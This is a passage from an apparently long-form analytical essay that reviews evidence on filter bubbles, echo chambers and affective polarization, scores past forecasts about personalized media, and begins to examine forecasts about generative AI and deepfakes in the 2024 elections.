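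Both intervals come close to zero (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the reduction), so either result alone would be modest evidence, but together they are more convincing because opposite changes produced opposite effects. Participants were probably not guessing what the researchers wanted, since 74% noticed no change in their experience of X. Short surveys inside the feed showed that hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder at the time, but those feelings had faded by the end of the experiment.

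A week of seeing less hostility thus changed users' feelings, while three months of seeing less like-minded content on Facebook did not. The comparison is imperfect because the platforms, years and follow-up times differ, but it suggests that what a post says about the other side may matter more than which side it comes from. In the second experiment, the added posts came from the user's own side and made people colder toward their opponents. A bubble full of such posts could polarize people, while one full of friendly posts from the same side might not.

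The test lasted only a week, which leaves open whether people get used to a calmer feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer version, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025. It divided 9,386 users of X, Facebook and Reddit between the normal rankings and five alternatives designed to calm or inform people. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other by 1.5 degrees. They reduced the full index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations.

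That is a small effect, and the study found no significant change in support for political violence or in empathy with the other side. A platform may be able to achieve a larger effect, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and people do most of their scrolling on phones. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the services, although they spent slightly more time on X.

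Two of the five rankings had statistically significant effects individually. One promoted posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning and demoted insults and outrage, much as the earlier experiment had done. The other added stories from 95 reputable news organizations across the political spectrum, which Stray and colleagues matched by topic to each user's interests. This ranking reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations. X's own algorithm, by contrast, had cut posts from news organizations by more than half in 2023.

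## Polarization across age groups, countries and decades

The United States did become more divided. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2024) calculated in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* that Americans who identified with a party rated it 27.4 degrees warmer than the other party in 1978, on a 100-degree feeling thermometer, and 56.3 degrees warmer in 2020.

Opinions on issues changed less than feelings. Kenworthy (2025), in *The Good Society*, concludes that Americans have sorted themselves more cleanly into the two parties without moving away from the center on policy, while their elected representatives have both sorted and moved away from the center. Sunstein's mechanism, group polarization, should have made people's opinions more extreme, but sorting can happen without anyone changing their opinions. If a conservative Democrat becomes a Republican, the parties end up further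 apart although the voter holds the same views.

If personalized media drove polarization, polarization should have grown fastest among the people who used the internet most, and it should have grown in other countries as the internet spread there.

### Older Americans polarized faster

Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro tested the first of these expectations by comparing age groups. In 2012, 80% of Americans aged 18 to 39 used social media, compared with fewer than 20% of those aged 75 and over. They took their polarization data from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey that interviews a representative sample face to face. Their index combined several measures, including the thermometer gap, how often people voted for the same party for president and Congress, and how consistently they took liberal or conservative positions.

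From 1996 to 2016, the index rose by 0.28, or 28% above its 1996 level. It rose by 0.23 among people aged 18 to 39 and by 0.47 among people aged 65 and over. For affective polarization alone, the increase was three times as large in the older group, according to Brown University's *Web use does not account for the rapid growth in political polarization* (2017). Yet fewer than 40% of the older group got information about the 2016 campaign online, compared with more than 75% of the younger group.

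The internet could still be the main cause if it affected older people much more strongly. Dividing each group's increase by the share who got campaign news online gives roughly 1.2 for the older group and 0.3 for the younger one, so the effect per user would have to be about four times as large among older people. In the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources, Nyhan and colleagues found no difference by age.

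The age comparison has weaknesses. *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization*, Polarization Research Lab's critical summary of the 2017 paper, points out that the average hides some differences between measures. When the economists grouped people by predicted internet use instead of age, voting for a single party and holding consistent positions both increased more among the likely heavy users. They predicted internet use from traits such as age, education and race. They also never directly compared people inside echo chambers with people outside them. Their model linked at most 17% of the rise in polarization to internet use.

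The timing is also less reassuring than the twenty-year totals. An earlier version of the paper, *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?* (2017), stopped at 2012 and found an increase of only 0.05 among people under 40. Its index had nine measures instead of eight, so the two versions are not strictly comparable. But if the indexes are close, most of the increase among young adults came between 2012 and 2016, when many of them were using ranked feeds. Donald Trump's first campaign fell in the same period, and its effect cannot be separated from that of ranked feeds in these data.

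### Twelve countries, one internet

Comparing countries avoids some of these problems, because the internet spread through all wealthy democracies at about the same time. For their 2024 paper, the three economists used 149 surveys from twelve countries to estimate how fast affective polarization had changed in each. The figures below are in thermometer degrees per decade, and most series begin between the late 1960s and the early 1980s.

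| | Whole period | Before 2000 | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.6 | 2.8 | 9.3 |
| Switzerland | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| France | 2.6 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Denmark | 2.1 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Canada | 1.5 | −0.1 | 4.7 |
| New Zealand | 1.4 | −2.7 | 3.4 |
| Japan | −0.3 | −2.3 | 6.6 |
| Australia | −0.5 | −4.7 | 0.5 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| Norway | −1.5 | −3.0 | 0.4 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | −5.3 | 3.4 |
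| Germany | −3.7 | −4.6 | −2.4 |

Over the whole period, polarization rose in six countries and fell in six. It did not rise faster in countries where online news grew faster. In Germany, hostility between parties kept falling after 2000, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the internet increases polarization everywhere.

But the first column mostly covers years before many people were online. After 2000, polarization rose in ten of the twelve countries, and in eleven, all but Switzerland, the trend was more upward than before. Twelve coin tosses would produce eleven or more heads only about three times in a thousand, so something probably changed in many of these countries at once. That could be the internet or anything else these countries went through together, such as the 2008 financial crisis.

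The later trends are also imprecise. Some rest on only three surveys, and question wording varied between countries. Only the American increase and the German decrease are clearly different from zero. The economists became more cautious as they added data. In a 2020 version with nine countries, they wrote that the results were "less consistent" with explanations based on the internet. In the 2024 version, they wrote only that the two trends show no positive association, and that twelve countries are too few for firm conclusions.

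Of the eight factors the economists tested, polarization among politicians was the most closely associated with affective polarization. Chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about once in a hundred tries. With eight factors, though, the chance that at least one would look this strong by luck was about 8%, if the tests were independent. It is also unclear which causes which, since politicians may respond to angry voters as well as anger them.

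A country can become more polarized without individuals becoming more partisan if its more partisan groups grow. In *Demographic Change and Political Polarization in the United States* (2018), Boxell estimated that changes in the population could account for 25% to 59% of the increase in American polarization between 1984 and 2016. That estimate assumes each group's tendency to polarize stayed fixed, a strong assumption over three decades.

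### Places that got the internet first

Other researchers found effects by comparing places instead of age groups. Rules about the use of public land and roadsides made laying cable cheaper in some US states than in others. Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar (2017) used these rules in *The Hostile Audience* to separate the effect of broadband from the traits of the people who chose to buy it. In surveys from 2004 and 2008, they found that broadband access increased hostility toward the other party and led partisans to consume more partisan media.

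The broadband finding supports Sunstein's forecast more than Pariser's. Facebook was new at the time and Google did not yet personalize results for logged-out users, so broadband mainly gave people a larger choice of sources. Lelkes told VOA that broadband's effect on polarization was "only about a 1- or 2-point increase", in a period when polarization grew by about 15 points.

A forecast can therefore come true even though the predicted cause explains little of the outcome. Suppose a country's thermometer gap grows from 30 degrees to 45 while 60% of the population gets broadband. If getting broadband widens a person's gap by 2 degrees, it adds 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 degrees to the national average, or 8% of the increase. Someone who had predicted that the internet would divide the country would have been right that the division would grow and that the internet would contribute to it, but 92% of the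 increase would have happened without the internet.

The economist Nikita Melnikov describes a larger test, based on the spread of 3G, the first widely used mobile broadband, in an abstract for a 2024 seminar at the Toulouse School of Economics. The data cover 1,765,114 Americans in 31,499 ZIP codes between 2008 and 2017. Melnikov compares changes in opinion in places that had just got 3G with changes over the same years in places that did not yet have it. After 3G arrived, Democratic voters became more liberal and Republican voters became more conservative.

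Melnikov attributes part of this to misinformation among Republicans and to traditional news among Democrats. The effect of traditional news doesn't fit the idea of a filter bubble, because traditional outlets mostly publish the same stories for every reader. Sorting may also explain some of the change. Gallup's daily polls interviewed different people each time, so the average Democrat could have become more liberal because conservative Democrats left the party.

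In other countries, researchers found political effects that were not polarization in the usual sense. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2020), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, studied 840,537 people in 116 countries and found that mobile internet lowered approval of governments, partly by informing people about real corruption, but only where the internet was uncensored. *Mobile Internet and the Rise of Communitarian Politics* covers 82,094 municipalities in twenty European countries from 2007 to 2017 and found that mobile internet increased votes for nationalist parties hostile to outsiders and minorities. Both results suggest that the internet made consensus harder in some places, but they do not show that like-minded content was responsible, because the studies measured access to a mobile signal rather than what people read.

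### A dispute over email contacts

*Socializing Alone*, a working paper from January 2026, comes closer to the forecast because it measures the effect of having more like-minded connections rather than the effect of getting online. Enikolopov, Petrova and colleagues (2026) took advantage of a quarrel between Facebook and Google:

1. New Facebook users could import their email contacts and find friends among them with a few clicks.
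2. In November 2010, Google stopped new users from importing Gmail contacts automatically. Other email services still allowed it.
3. Until April 2012, when Facebook dropped the feature, two new users who both had Gmail were therefore less likely to connect.
4. Email services were popular in different places, so the dispute happened to make it easier for some counties to form ties with socially similar counties, and harder for others.

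The differences in friendship networks were still visible in 2016 and 2020. Where the dispute had increased homophily, people spent more time on Facebook and less time with others in person. A one-standard-deviation increase in homophily reduced visits to bars and restaurants by about 25%.

People in these counties became less likely to call themselves "strong" Democrats or Republicans, whereas Sunstein's theory predicts that they should have become more partisan. Two voters picked at random from the same county also became less likely to support the same party. Enikolopov and colleagues suggest that people were spending less time with neighbors who had been politically similar to begin with, so an online echo chamber may have partly replaced an offline one.

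The result covers several years and whole communities, which the Facebook experiments could not. Email habits from before the dispute did not predict the outcomes, as they should have if Gmail users had simply been different from other people to begin with. However, some of the effects are surprisingly large. The same increase in homophily raised time on social media by more than 70%, which is a reason to wait for replication. Strength of party identification also differs from dislike of the other party.

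### Counting studies

Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues reviewed 496 articles from around the world in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (2022), the most frequently cited evidence against the internet. They recorded whether each article linked digital media to good or bad outcomes for democracy. A clear majority of the articles on polarization linked heavier digital media use to more polarization. Most articles also found lower trust in institutions, but many found more political participation and knowledge. The harmful associations appeared mainly in established democracies, and most of the beneficial ones in emerging democracies.

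This is strong evidence that digital media and polarization often go together, but weaker evidence for the forecast, because only 24 of the articles could support conclusions about cause. The review also counted only the direction of each result, so an effect of 0.02 standard deviations would count as much as one of 0.5.

The review also combined results that point to opposite mechanisms. It included the 2017 Twitter experiment by Bail and colleagues among the evidence that digital media polarize people, although the experiment showed participants more opposing views, the reverse of a filter bubble. The review's findings on echo chambers were similarly divided. Several articles showed that search engines and social media broadened people's news diets, while studies of online networks kept finding clusters of like-minded people.

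Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found few null results and considered whether researchers had left some unpublished. They asked for unpublished work through large mailing lists and received nothing suitable. Only 13 of the 354 associations they examined came from studies with analysis plans registered in advance. Their search ended in September 2021, so their review does not include the null results from Facebook and Instagram that appeared in 2023.

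Newer work also found no significant effect on a related question, whether social media lead people to believe different facts. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) combined two large panels of Americans, one from the 2020 election and one from the pandemic, with records of their online activity. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram more did not significantly reduce people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. The review had linked digital media to greater *exposure* to misinformation, but the two findings are compatible if people often see false claims without believing them.

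### Effects on people who never log in

All these comparisons can't easily detect an effect that reaches everyone, as Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro acknowledged in 2017. If social media made young adults more partisan, politicians and television channels might adapt to them, and older people would then encounter more partisan politicians and programming without going online.

Clementson (2026), a communication researcher at the University of Georgia, makes a version of this argument in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*. The commentary, published in November, describes ranking by engagement as a "selection environment". Ranking brings some messages more attention, the people who post them learn which kinds spread, and the supply of messages gradually changes for everyone. Experiments that change only the participants' feeds could therefore find little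 short-term persuasion even if ranking was causing serious harm.

Comparing people with and without broadband could miss much of the internet's effect. In the earlier example, the internet adds 2 degrees for each person with broadband. Suppose it also leads politicians to attack one another more, which adds 6 degrees to everyone's gap. The internet then accounts for 7.2 of the 15 degrees, or nearly half. But a researcher who compares the two groups will still find a difference of 2 degrees, because the other 6 affect both. The researcher would find the same difference if cable television had caused the extra 6 degrees.

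Researchers have measured some steps in this argument. Milli and colleagues showed that Twitter's ranking favored angry political tweets. Ceylan and Wood (2026) report in *From likes to trusts* that users quickly learn from likes to share attention-grabbing content, even when it is inaccurate. But they studied ordinary users, and it is still a conjecture that ranking has changed what politicians, journalists and activists produce enough to divide people who never see a feed.

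American polarization was already rising in the 1970s, and some of the division between politicians goes back to the realignment of the South after the civil rights era. Ranked feeds came later, so they could have accelerated these trends but could not have started them. In a summary of their work for the Cato Institute, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro wrote that the internet's indirect effects would have to be "quite large, relative to the direct effect" for it to be the primary driver of polarization. In their example, indirect effects five times as large as the direct effect still explain less than half of the increase.

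Almost any forecast can be defended against a null result by claiming that the effect reaches users and non-users equally, so that claim needs tests of its own. According to its former head of product, X changed how much weight its ranking gives to replies in 2026, which may allow one such test. If ranking shapes what politicians write, then among those who post on several services, posts on X should have become less provocative after the change, relative to their posts elsewhere.

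## Which forecasts held and which kinds of prediction failed

Researchers who have read much of the same evidence still disagree about whether the forecasters were right. In 2022, the Reuters Institute reviewers found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 129 studies in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* and concluded that the findings on the whole supported the echo chamber hypothesis. They counted 76 studies in favor, 27 with mixed results and 26 with little or no support.

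### Why the reviewers disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because Hartmann and colleagues used "echo chamber" for both Sunstein's idea and Pariser's. The 76 supporting studies showed that people with similar views cluster together online, but this could happen because an algorithm brought them together or because they found each other. A majority of studies can therefore find evidence of echo chambers even if hardly any find evidence of filter bubbles.

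Most of the remaining disagreement about echo chambers comes from differences in method. Of the 129 studies, 85 analyzed data from the platforms, usually as networks. Researchers download a set of retweets or follows, link the users who interact, use software to find densely connected groups, and check whether the members of each group share a political view. Another 20 studies were surveys, most of which asked people about all the media they used. Network studies usually found echo chambers, while surveys usually found little sign of them. Both findings can be true of the same person, since someone who retweets only left-wing accounts may still get mixed news elsewhere.

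Even on a single service, the answer can depend on which kind of contact researchers count. In one study that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, reposting on China's Weibo pushed users apart, while commenting brought them closer to agreement. Network data also overrepresent the most active users. Some researchers infer people's politics from their connections and then use those politics to explain the same connections, which is circular. Surveys rely on self-reports and tend to err in the other direction.

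The Reuters Institute reviewers defined an echo chamber as an enclosed media space, which ruled out evidence from single platforms. By that strict standard, British studies estimated that 6% to 8% of the public were in partisan online news echo chambers. A 2020 survey of seven countries found that about 5% of people in most of them used only news sources that leaned one way. The figure exceeded 10% only in the United States.

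That exception matters because 54 of the 129 studies in the larger review covered the United States. Studies from the United States and Britain found evidence of echo chambers more often than studies from Germany, France and the Netherlands. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that divided societies may produce divided networks, rather than the reverse.

Bruns is more skeptical than either group of reviewers, and in a later book chapter he proposed retiring both terms. His case is strongest for search engines. In a 2018 study he cites, Google News kept sending American users to the same five mainstream outlets, so the results were too uniform rather than too personal. But his 2019 article defines a filter bubble as a group of people who choose to communicate with one another to the exclusion of outsiders, and the definition does not mention algorithms. Evidence that most people talk to outsiders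 therefore counts heavily against that kind of bubble, but only indirectly against Pariser's claim about what software hides.

Dahlgren (2021), in *A critical review of filter bubbles and a comparison with selective exposure*, separates two claims that Pariser had linked. Dahlgren considers the claim that personalization gives people different information well supported but trivial, and the claim that it polarizes society interesting but speculative. Dahlgren also draws on older psychological research, in which people moderately preferred information that supported their views, by about 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.46 for political information. The same research found a much weaker urge to avoid challenging information, so clicking on an agreeable story doesn't mean that someone wants the others hidden.

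None of these reviews covers the experiment in which Gauthier and colleagues switched on X's algorithm, or the one in which Ludwig and colleagues' biased news recommender shifted moderates' opinions. Those experiments make it harder to call the claim that personalization changes opinions speculative, but the further claim that these changes lead to a divided society is still speculative.

More recently, Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, that knowing about the algorithm does not protect people from it. *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions* reports their survey of 451 Romanian Facebook users during an election season in spring 2025. They based their conclusion on one group of fairly young users who scored high on awareness of the algorithm and also on confirmation bias and repetitive engagement.

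This is weak evidence because the survey recorded participants' impressions of their feeds rather than the feeds' contents. Participants rated statements such as whether opinions in their feed reinforced their beliefs. Only 6.8% of the people who opened the questionnaire finished it. Opariuc-Dan and colleagues also dropped their questions on exposure to echo chambers because the answers were too inconsistent. Their abstract describes the high-scoring group as the largest of three, but their figures imply that it was the smallest, with about 7% of the sample. The group averaged 1.3 to 2 standard deviations above the sample mean, which is impossible for half of a sample when everyone else scores close to the mean.

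### Scoring the forecasts

The table shows how well Sunstein's and Pariser's forecasts and the two statements from the 2004 survey of experts held up on each of the five links. One statement predicted that most people would filter out challenging views by 2014 and that consensus would suffer. The other predicted that groups of zealots would grow. "Partly held" means a claim was right for some services, groups or countries. A dash means the forecast did not clearly address the link.

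| | Sunstein, 2001 | Pariser, 2011 | Survey: filtering | Survey: zealots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Heavy tailoring | Held | Partly held | — | — |
| 2. Narrower range of views | Untestable as worded | Failed | Failed | — |
| 3. Main cause of narrowing | Held (choice) | Failed (algorithms) | — | — |
| 4. Attitudes change | Partly held | Partly held | — | — |
| 5. Society more divided | Partly held | Untestable as worded | Untestable as worded | Partly held |

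Pariser's prediction of heavy tailoring only partly held. He relied heavily on Google, where the 2012–13 audit found modest personalization that mostly reflected location. Social media feeds and TikTok fit his description far better.

Pariser's prediction about narrowing failed because he claimed too much. He wrote in his book, as Dahlgren quotes it, "You don't see the things that don't interest you at all", but Facebook's ranking in 2014 removed only a small part of the opposing news that friends shared. A weaker prediction, that ranking would remove some opposing material from some people's feeds, would have been right. The survey statement failed because it was about "most people", and only a minority turned out to have one-sided news diets. Sunstein's "numerous people" could describe either a minority or a majority.

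Sunstein predicted the cause of narrower exposure better than Pariser did. On Google, on YouTube after 2019 and in direct visits to news sites, people's own habits separated them more than software did. On Facebook, most of the narrowing for liberals came from who their friends were, before the algorithm ranked any posts. This conclusion could change, because an algorithm can influence whom people follow, and researchers know little about ordinary users of TikTok.

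Sunstein's and Pariser's predictions about attitudes both partly held, for different reasons. Sunstein's claim about discussion among like-minded people had strong experimental support before he wrote, but most of the later online experiments changed what people saw rather than whom they talked to. Pariser thought that a personalized feed would shape its user's identity. In some later experiments, feeds changed some of users' opinions, but not in the largest experiments on Facebook.

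Sunstein deserves some credit on the last link, because hostility between American parties grew and broadband contributed a little to it. But hostility fell in Germany, and most of the American increase seems to have other causes. Pariser made a stronger claim about this link in his book than in his talk. He called the filter bubble "a centrifugal force, pulling us apart", but gave no date and no measure of how far apart. The survey statement had a date, but judging whether "meaningful consensus" had become "difficult or impossible" would require an agreed measure of it.

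The forecast about zealots held up fairly well. Even Bruns, who rejects the idea of sealed bubbles, writes that fringe groups used social media to find and encourage one another and to spread their views with considerable success. But nobody can check whether the number of zealots increased between 2004 and 2014, because there is no count from 2004.

### How likely steps add up to an unlikely forecast

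Several of these predictions held up, but the full sequence, in which algorithms enclose people in filter bubbles and thereby divide a country, has not happened as described. Forecasters should have expected a mixed result, because five independent steps that are each 80% likely have only about a 33% chance of all happening.

A forecaster who finds every step of a story convincing may feel about 80% sure of the whole story and be badly overconfident. The *Brier score* measures that error as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

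| Stated chance of the whole | Score if it fails | Score if it comes true | Average score if the true chance is 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| 33% | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

The forecaster who said 80% does better if the whole chain comes true, but would have twice the average penalty over many such forecasts.

Scoring each link separately gives a fairer picture of what a forecaster knew. Suppose a forecaster gave each of five links an 80% chance, and three held while two failed. The average score would be (3 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 5 = 0.28, where lower is better. Giving every link 50% would have scored 0.25, so the forecaster was overconfident even though most of the links held.

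The 33% depends on the links being independent. If they always held or failed together, the chance that all of them hold would be 80%. Real links are usually somewhere in between. For example, a service that barely tailors its content cannot narrow anyone's view by much. The figure for each link should therefore be its chance of holding if the earlier ones hold.

A society can also become divided without the chain. Suppose the chain has a 33% chance of dividing a country, and other causes, such as party politics or cable television, have an independent 50% chance. The chance that neither divides it is 0.67 × 0.5, or about 34%. The chance of division is therefore about 66%, twice the chance from the chain alone.

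The 2004 survey cannot be scored this way because respondents could only agree, disagree or challenge the statement. The 32% who agreed with the statement on filtering were a share of people, not a probability. Agreement might have been 0% if every expert had thought the prediction 40% likely, and 100% if every expert had thought it 60% likely.

The Pew Research Center also acknowledged that experts often agreed with only one part of a prediction. The comments in Elon University's *The 2004 Survey* include several examples. Benjamin Compaine, who had edited a book on the digital divide, thought people had practiced selective perception since long before the internet, but doubted that consensus would become impossible. An anonymous respondent agreed that people would filter, but said this might not lead to polarization because contact with challenging views could also polarize people. Bail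 and colleagues ran an experiment on Twitter thirteen years later and found some evidence of this effect among Republicans.

### What is known about forecasting social change

Forecasts about technology have often been more accurate than forecasts about its effects on people. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made between 1890 and 1940 with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so, and predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. Technical expertise helped little, if at all. In the scores above, forecasters also did best on the spread of tailoring and worse on its consequences.

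Information technology may also be one of the easier things to predict. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002) reports in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* that fewer than half arrived in time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications did. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) scored the accuracy of 81 forecasts from 0 to 1. Forecasts about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. These results make Negroponte's success with the Daily Me less surprising.

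Political forecasts have a worse reputation, largely because of research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers about two decades of predictions by several hundred experts. They did little better than chance and often worse than simple statistical rules. Experts who explained events through one big idea did worse than those who combined many smaller ones.

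*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports a large test, run in 2020 and 2021, of forecasts about social trends like those discussed here. Eighty-six teams of scientists received more than three years of American data on twelve measures, such as life satisfaction, racial bias and political polarization. They then made monthly predictions for a year on the measures they chose. On average, the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as extending the past trend, or than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public.

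The measure of polarization was the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' approval ratings. In the first round, the scientists predicted it better than the public did, though the evidence for this was not strong. In a second round six months later, with 120 teams, the scientists' errors were about twice as large as those of a straight line through past data.

Two results are directly relevant to Sunstein's "iron logic" and Pariser's certainty: teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, and teams that built past data into their forecasts did better than the roughly half that relied on theory or intuition. Teams with members who had published on a subject were also somewhat more accurate. But the tournament covered the first year of the pandemic and its forecasts extended only months ahead, so it is an imperfect guide to forecasts spanning a decade or two, which if anything leave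 more time for surprises.

Scientists also tend to overestimate effects. In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, Bowen (2022) examined 640 professional behavioral scientists' predictions of experimental results. The predictions were no better than simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect", and often worse, because the scientists overestimated how well interventions work. The no-effect rule would have predicted the polarization results of the 2020 Facebook experiments almost perfectly. It is a useful starting point, but it would have missed the shift in opinion on X.

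### What the failed predictions had in common

Critics have blamed several habits for the failures. Comparing the forecasts with one another gives a rough idea of which habits mattered.

Relying on one cause is a more serious weakness in a forecast about society than in one about a website. Pariser emphasized algorithms and underrated friends, habits and political parties. Sunstein also relied largely on one cause, people's own choices, and was mostly right about what narrows their news. He went wrong when he used the same cause to explain the state of a whole country, which has many other influences.

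The assumption that users are passive was a bigger source of error. Dahlgren points out that users in Pariser's account actively choose content but become malleable when they receive it. Pariser warned of an "information determinism" in which people's past clicks would determine their future. But clicks are an unreliable guide to what people want. Dahlgren gives the example of an atheist who visits a religious website to find arguments for a debate. On X, angry replies to opponents seem to have led the system to show users more posts from opponents, the reverse of what Pariser expected.

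Many of the forecasters also assumed that the technology would stay much as it was. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson did not foresee feeds full of strangers' posts, and neither did Sunstein, who imagined users picking their topics from menus. Gentzkow and Shapiro's more reassuring forecast made the same assumption, but language models can now tailor stories cheaply. One anonymous respondent to the 2004 survey avoided this mistake. In comments that Elon University published, the respondent predicted that most people would not understand the filters well enough to choose them, and that information would be filtered anyway in ways that were "surreptitious and insidious". Pariser made a similar argument in his book almost seven years later.

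Pariser's searches for "BP" and "Egypt" are the standard example of reasoning from anecdotes, though better evidence was available. A 2004 survey by the Pew Research Center and the University of Michigan had found that the internet was contributing to a wider awareness of political views, and Gentzkow and Shapiro's first results came out in 2010. The experts who worried about zealots also argued largely from impressions, but their forecast held up better because it depended on little more than extremists finding one another, which a few vivid cases can show. Pariser's forecast was about most people, and a few cases cannot show what happens to them.

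A forecast without a date or a measure is hard to prove wrong. Of the predictions in the scoring table, only the two survey statements had a deadline, and one of them failed in part. Pariser could have predicted, for example, that by 2014 Facebook's ranking would hide at least half of the opposing political news that a user's friends shared. The study by Bakshy and colleagues would have disproved this, because it found that the ranking hid 8% of such news for liberals and 5% for conservatives. A reader in 2011 could also have asked him why he expected half rather than a tenth.

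### What the optimists got wrong

People who rejected the warnings in 2004 often had good reasons. Alexandra Samuel, then at Harvard, expected people to spend more time online with fellow partisans, but also with fellow Red Sox fans and Labrador owners, and she thought politics would come up in those groups too. Her prediction describes later social media well. Bruns recounts that before Germany's 2017 election, a newspaper's analysis of Facebook found that followers of most parties still met on pages about news, entertainment and sport. Followers of the far-right AfD were the exception.

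Many optimists then assumed that people would benefit from meeting the other side. B. Keith Fulton of Verizon correctly predicted that extremists would find one another, but he also expected political discourse to improve as more people went online. Peter Van Ness, a consultant, reported far more "constructive, spirited dialogue" than before. Others expected citizens to get better at telling truth from rhetoric, or to arrive at a shared base of facts.

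More contact often brought irritation instead. In a 2016 Pew survey that Bruns cites, more than a quarter of American social media users had blocked or unfriended someone over political content. Bruns also notes that committed partisans seek out the other side's material mainly to attack it. Twitter's ranking added to the irritation by favoring angry political posts. The optimists therefore predicted more accurately than Pariser how much disagreement people would meet, but many of them were wrong about its effects.

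They also trusted the market. Gordon Strause, who worked at an internet company, had "faith that the right services will emerge". David Scott, a writer on online content, expected a backlash against personalization that would favor human editors and sites devoted to chance discoveries. Chance discoveries did return in feeds that recommend posts by strangers, but companies chose those posts largely by predicted engagement. On X, the share of posts from news organizations fell by more than half.

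Optimists and pessimists both tended to expect the internet to push everyone in one direction. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, had already shown that one technology can have opposite effects. His 1983 book *Forecasting the Telephone* reviewed predictions by experts and others about how the telephone would change people's lives. Pool pointed out that the telephone had helped make possible both the crowded skyscraper and the spread-out suburb. The internet similarly exposed many people to more news sources while helping a small minority organize around extreme views.

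### Learning from one case

A fear about a new medium can be correct even when it resembles earlier fears, so this history does not establish a rule that such fears are exaggerated. The psychologist Amy Orben gave that rule some support in 2020 by describing a repeating cycle of panic, in which radio, television, video games and social media each set off similar fears and researchers began again almost from nothing. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives examples of both overestimates and underestimates. People once predicted underwater cities, which nobody lives in today, while even some inventors and promoters underestimated computers and mobile phones.

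Four forecasts are also too few to show which habits cause failure. Pariser relied on anecdotes, assumed users were passive and gave no date, so we can't tell from his record which of these did the most harm. People study the filter bubble because it became famous, and forecasters who made the same mistakes but turned out to be right may have attracted less attention because there was no dispute to settle. A fair test would require collecting many forecasts about different technologies and recording their features before checking the results.

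Warnings are even harder to judge, because people may act on them. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), an interview study of the harms that forecasts can do, includes the concern that forecasts change behavior in ways that make them come true or prevent them from coming true. Pariser had asked engineers to change their code. If some of them did, the apparent failure of his forecast would partly reflect the success of his warning. This cannot fully explain the failure, since the Google audit began only about eighteen months after his book appeared and found little sign of political tailoring. Facebook's engineers changed its ranking many times over the following decade, but outsiders cannot tell how much his warning influenced those changes.

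## Later forecasts about generative AI and public opinion

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. It has prompted forecasts much like Sunstein's and Pariser's, in which a technology changes what people see, which then changes how they think or vote. Three of these forecasts were that AI-made fakes would swing the 2024 elections, that AI would persuade people by tailoring its arguments to each person, and that chatbots would become personal echo chambers.

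### Fakes in the 2024 elections

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum claimed that AI was "amplifying manipulated and distorted information that could destabilize societies" and called misinformation the world's most severe short-term risk. American experts warned of *deepfakes*, realistic AI-made recordings in which candidates appear to say or do things they never did. Sixteen states passed laws on AI in campaigns, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. People expected what The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) later called the "first AI election".

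A fake can swing an election only if someone makes it, a campaign or propagandist uses it, many voters see it, and enough of them change their votes. Suppose a fake video reaches 30% of voters, and 1% of those who see it switch from the leading candidate to the runner-up. That is 0.3% of all voters, and because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, the margin moves by 0.6 points. The video would reverse a half-point win but not a two-point win.

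The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024), which drew on interviews with 23 technology companies and seven US campaigns, reported that only a handful of candidates were using the AI tools available. This was partly because the campaigns' own polls had found that voters were nervous about AI. Three companies said campaigns would buy their products only if the public never found out.

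The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan then reviewed all 78 cases of AI use that *WIRED* had collected from elections around the world that year. They reported in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that 39 involved no intent to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. Ordinary edited or mislabeled footage, known as "cheap fakes", was about seven times as common as AI-made material in one American collection of election misinformation, and more than twenty times as common as deepfakes in Bangladesh.

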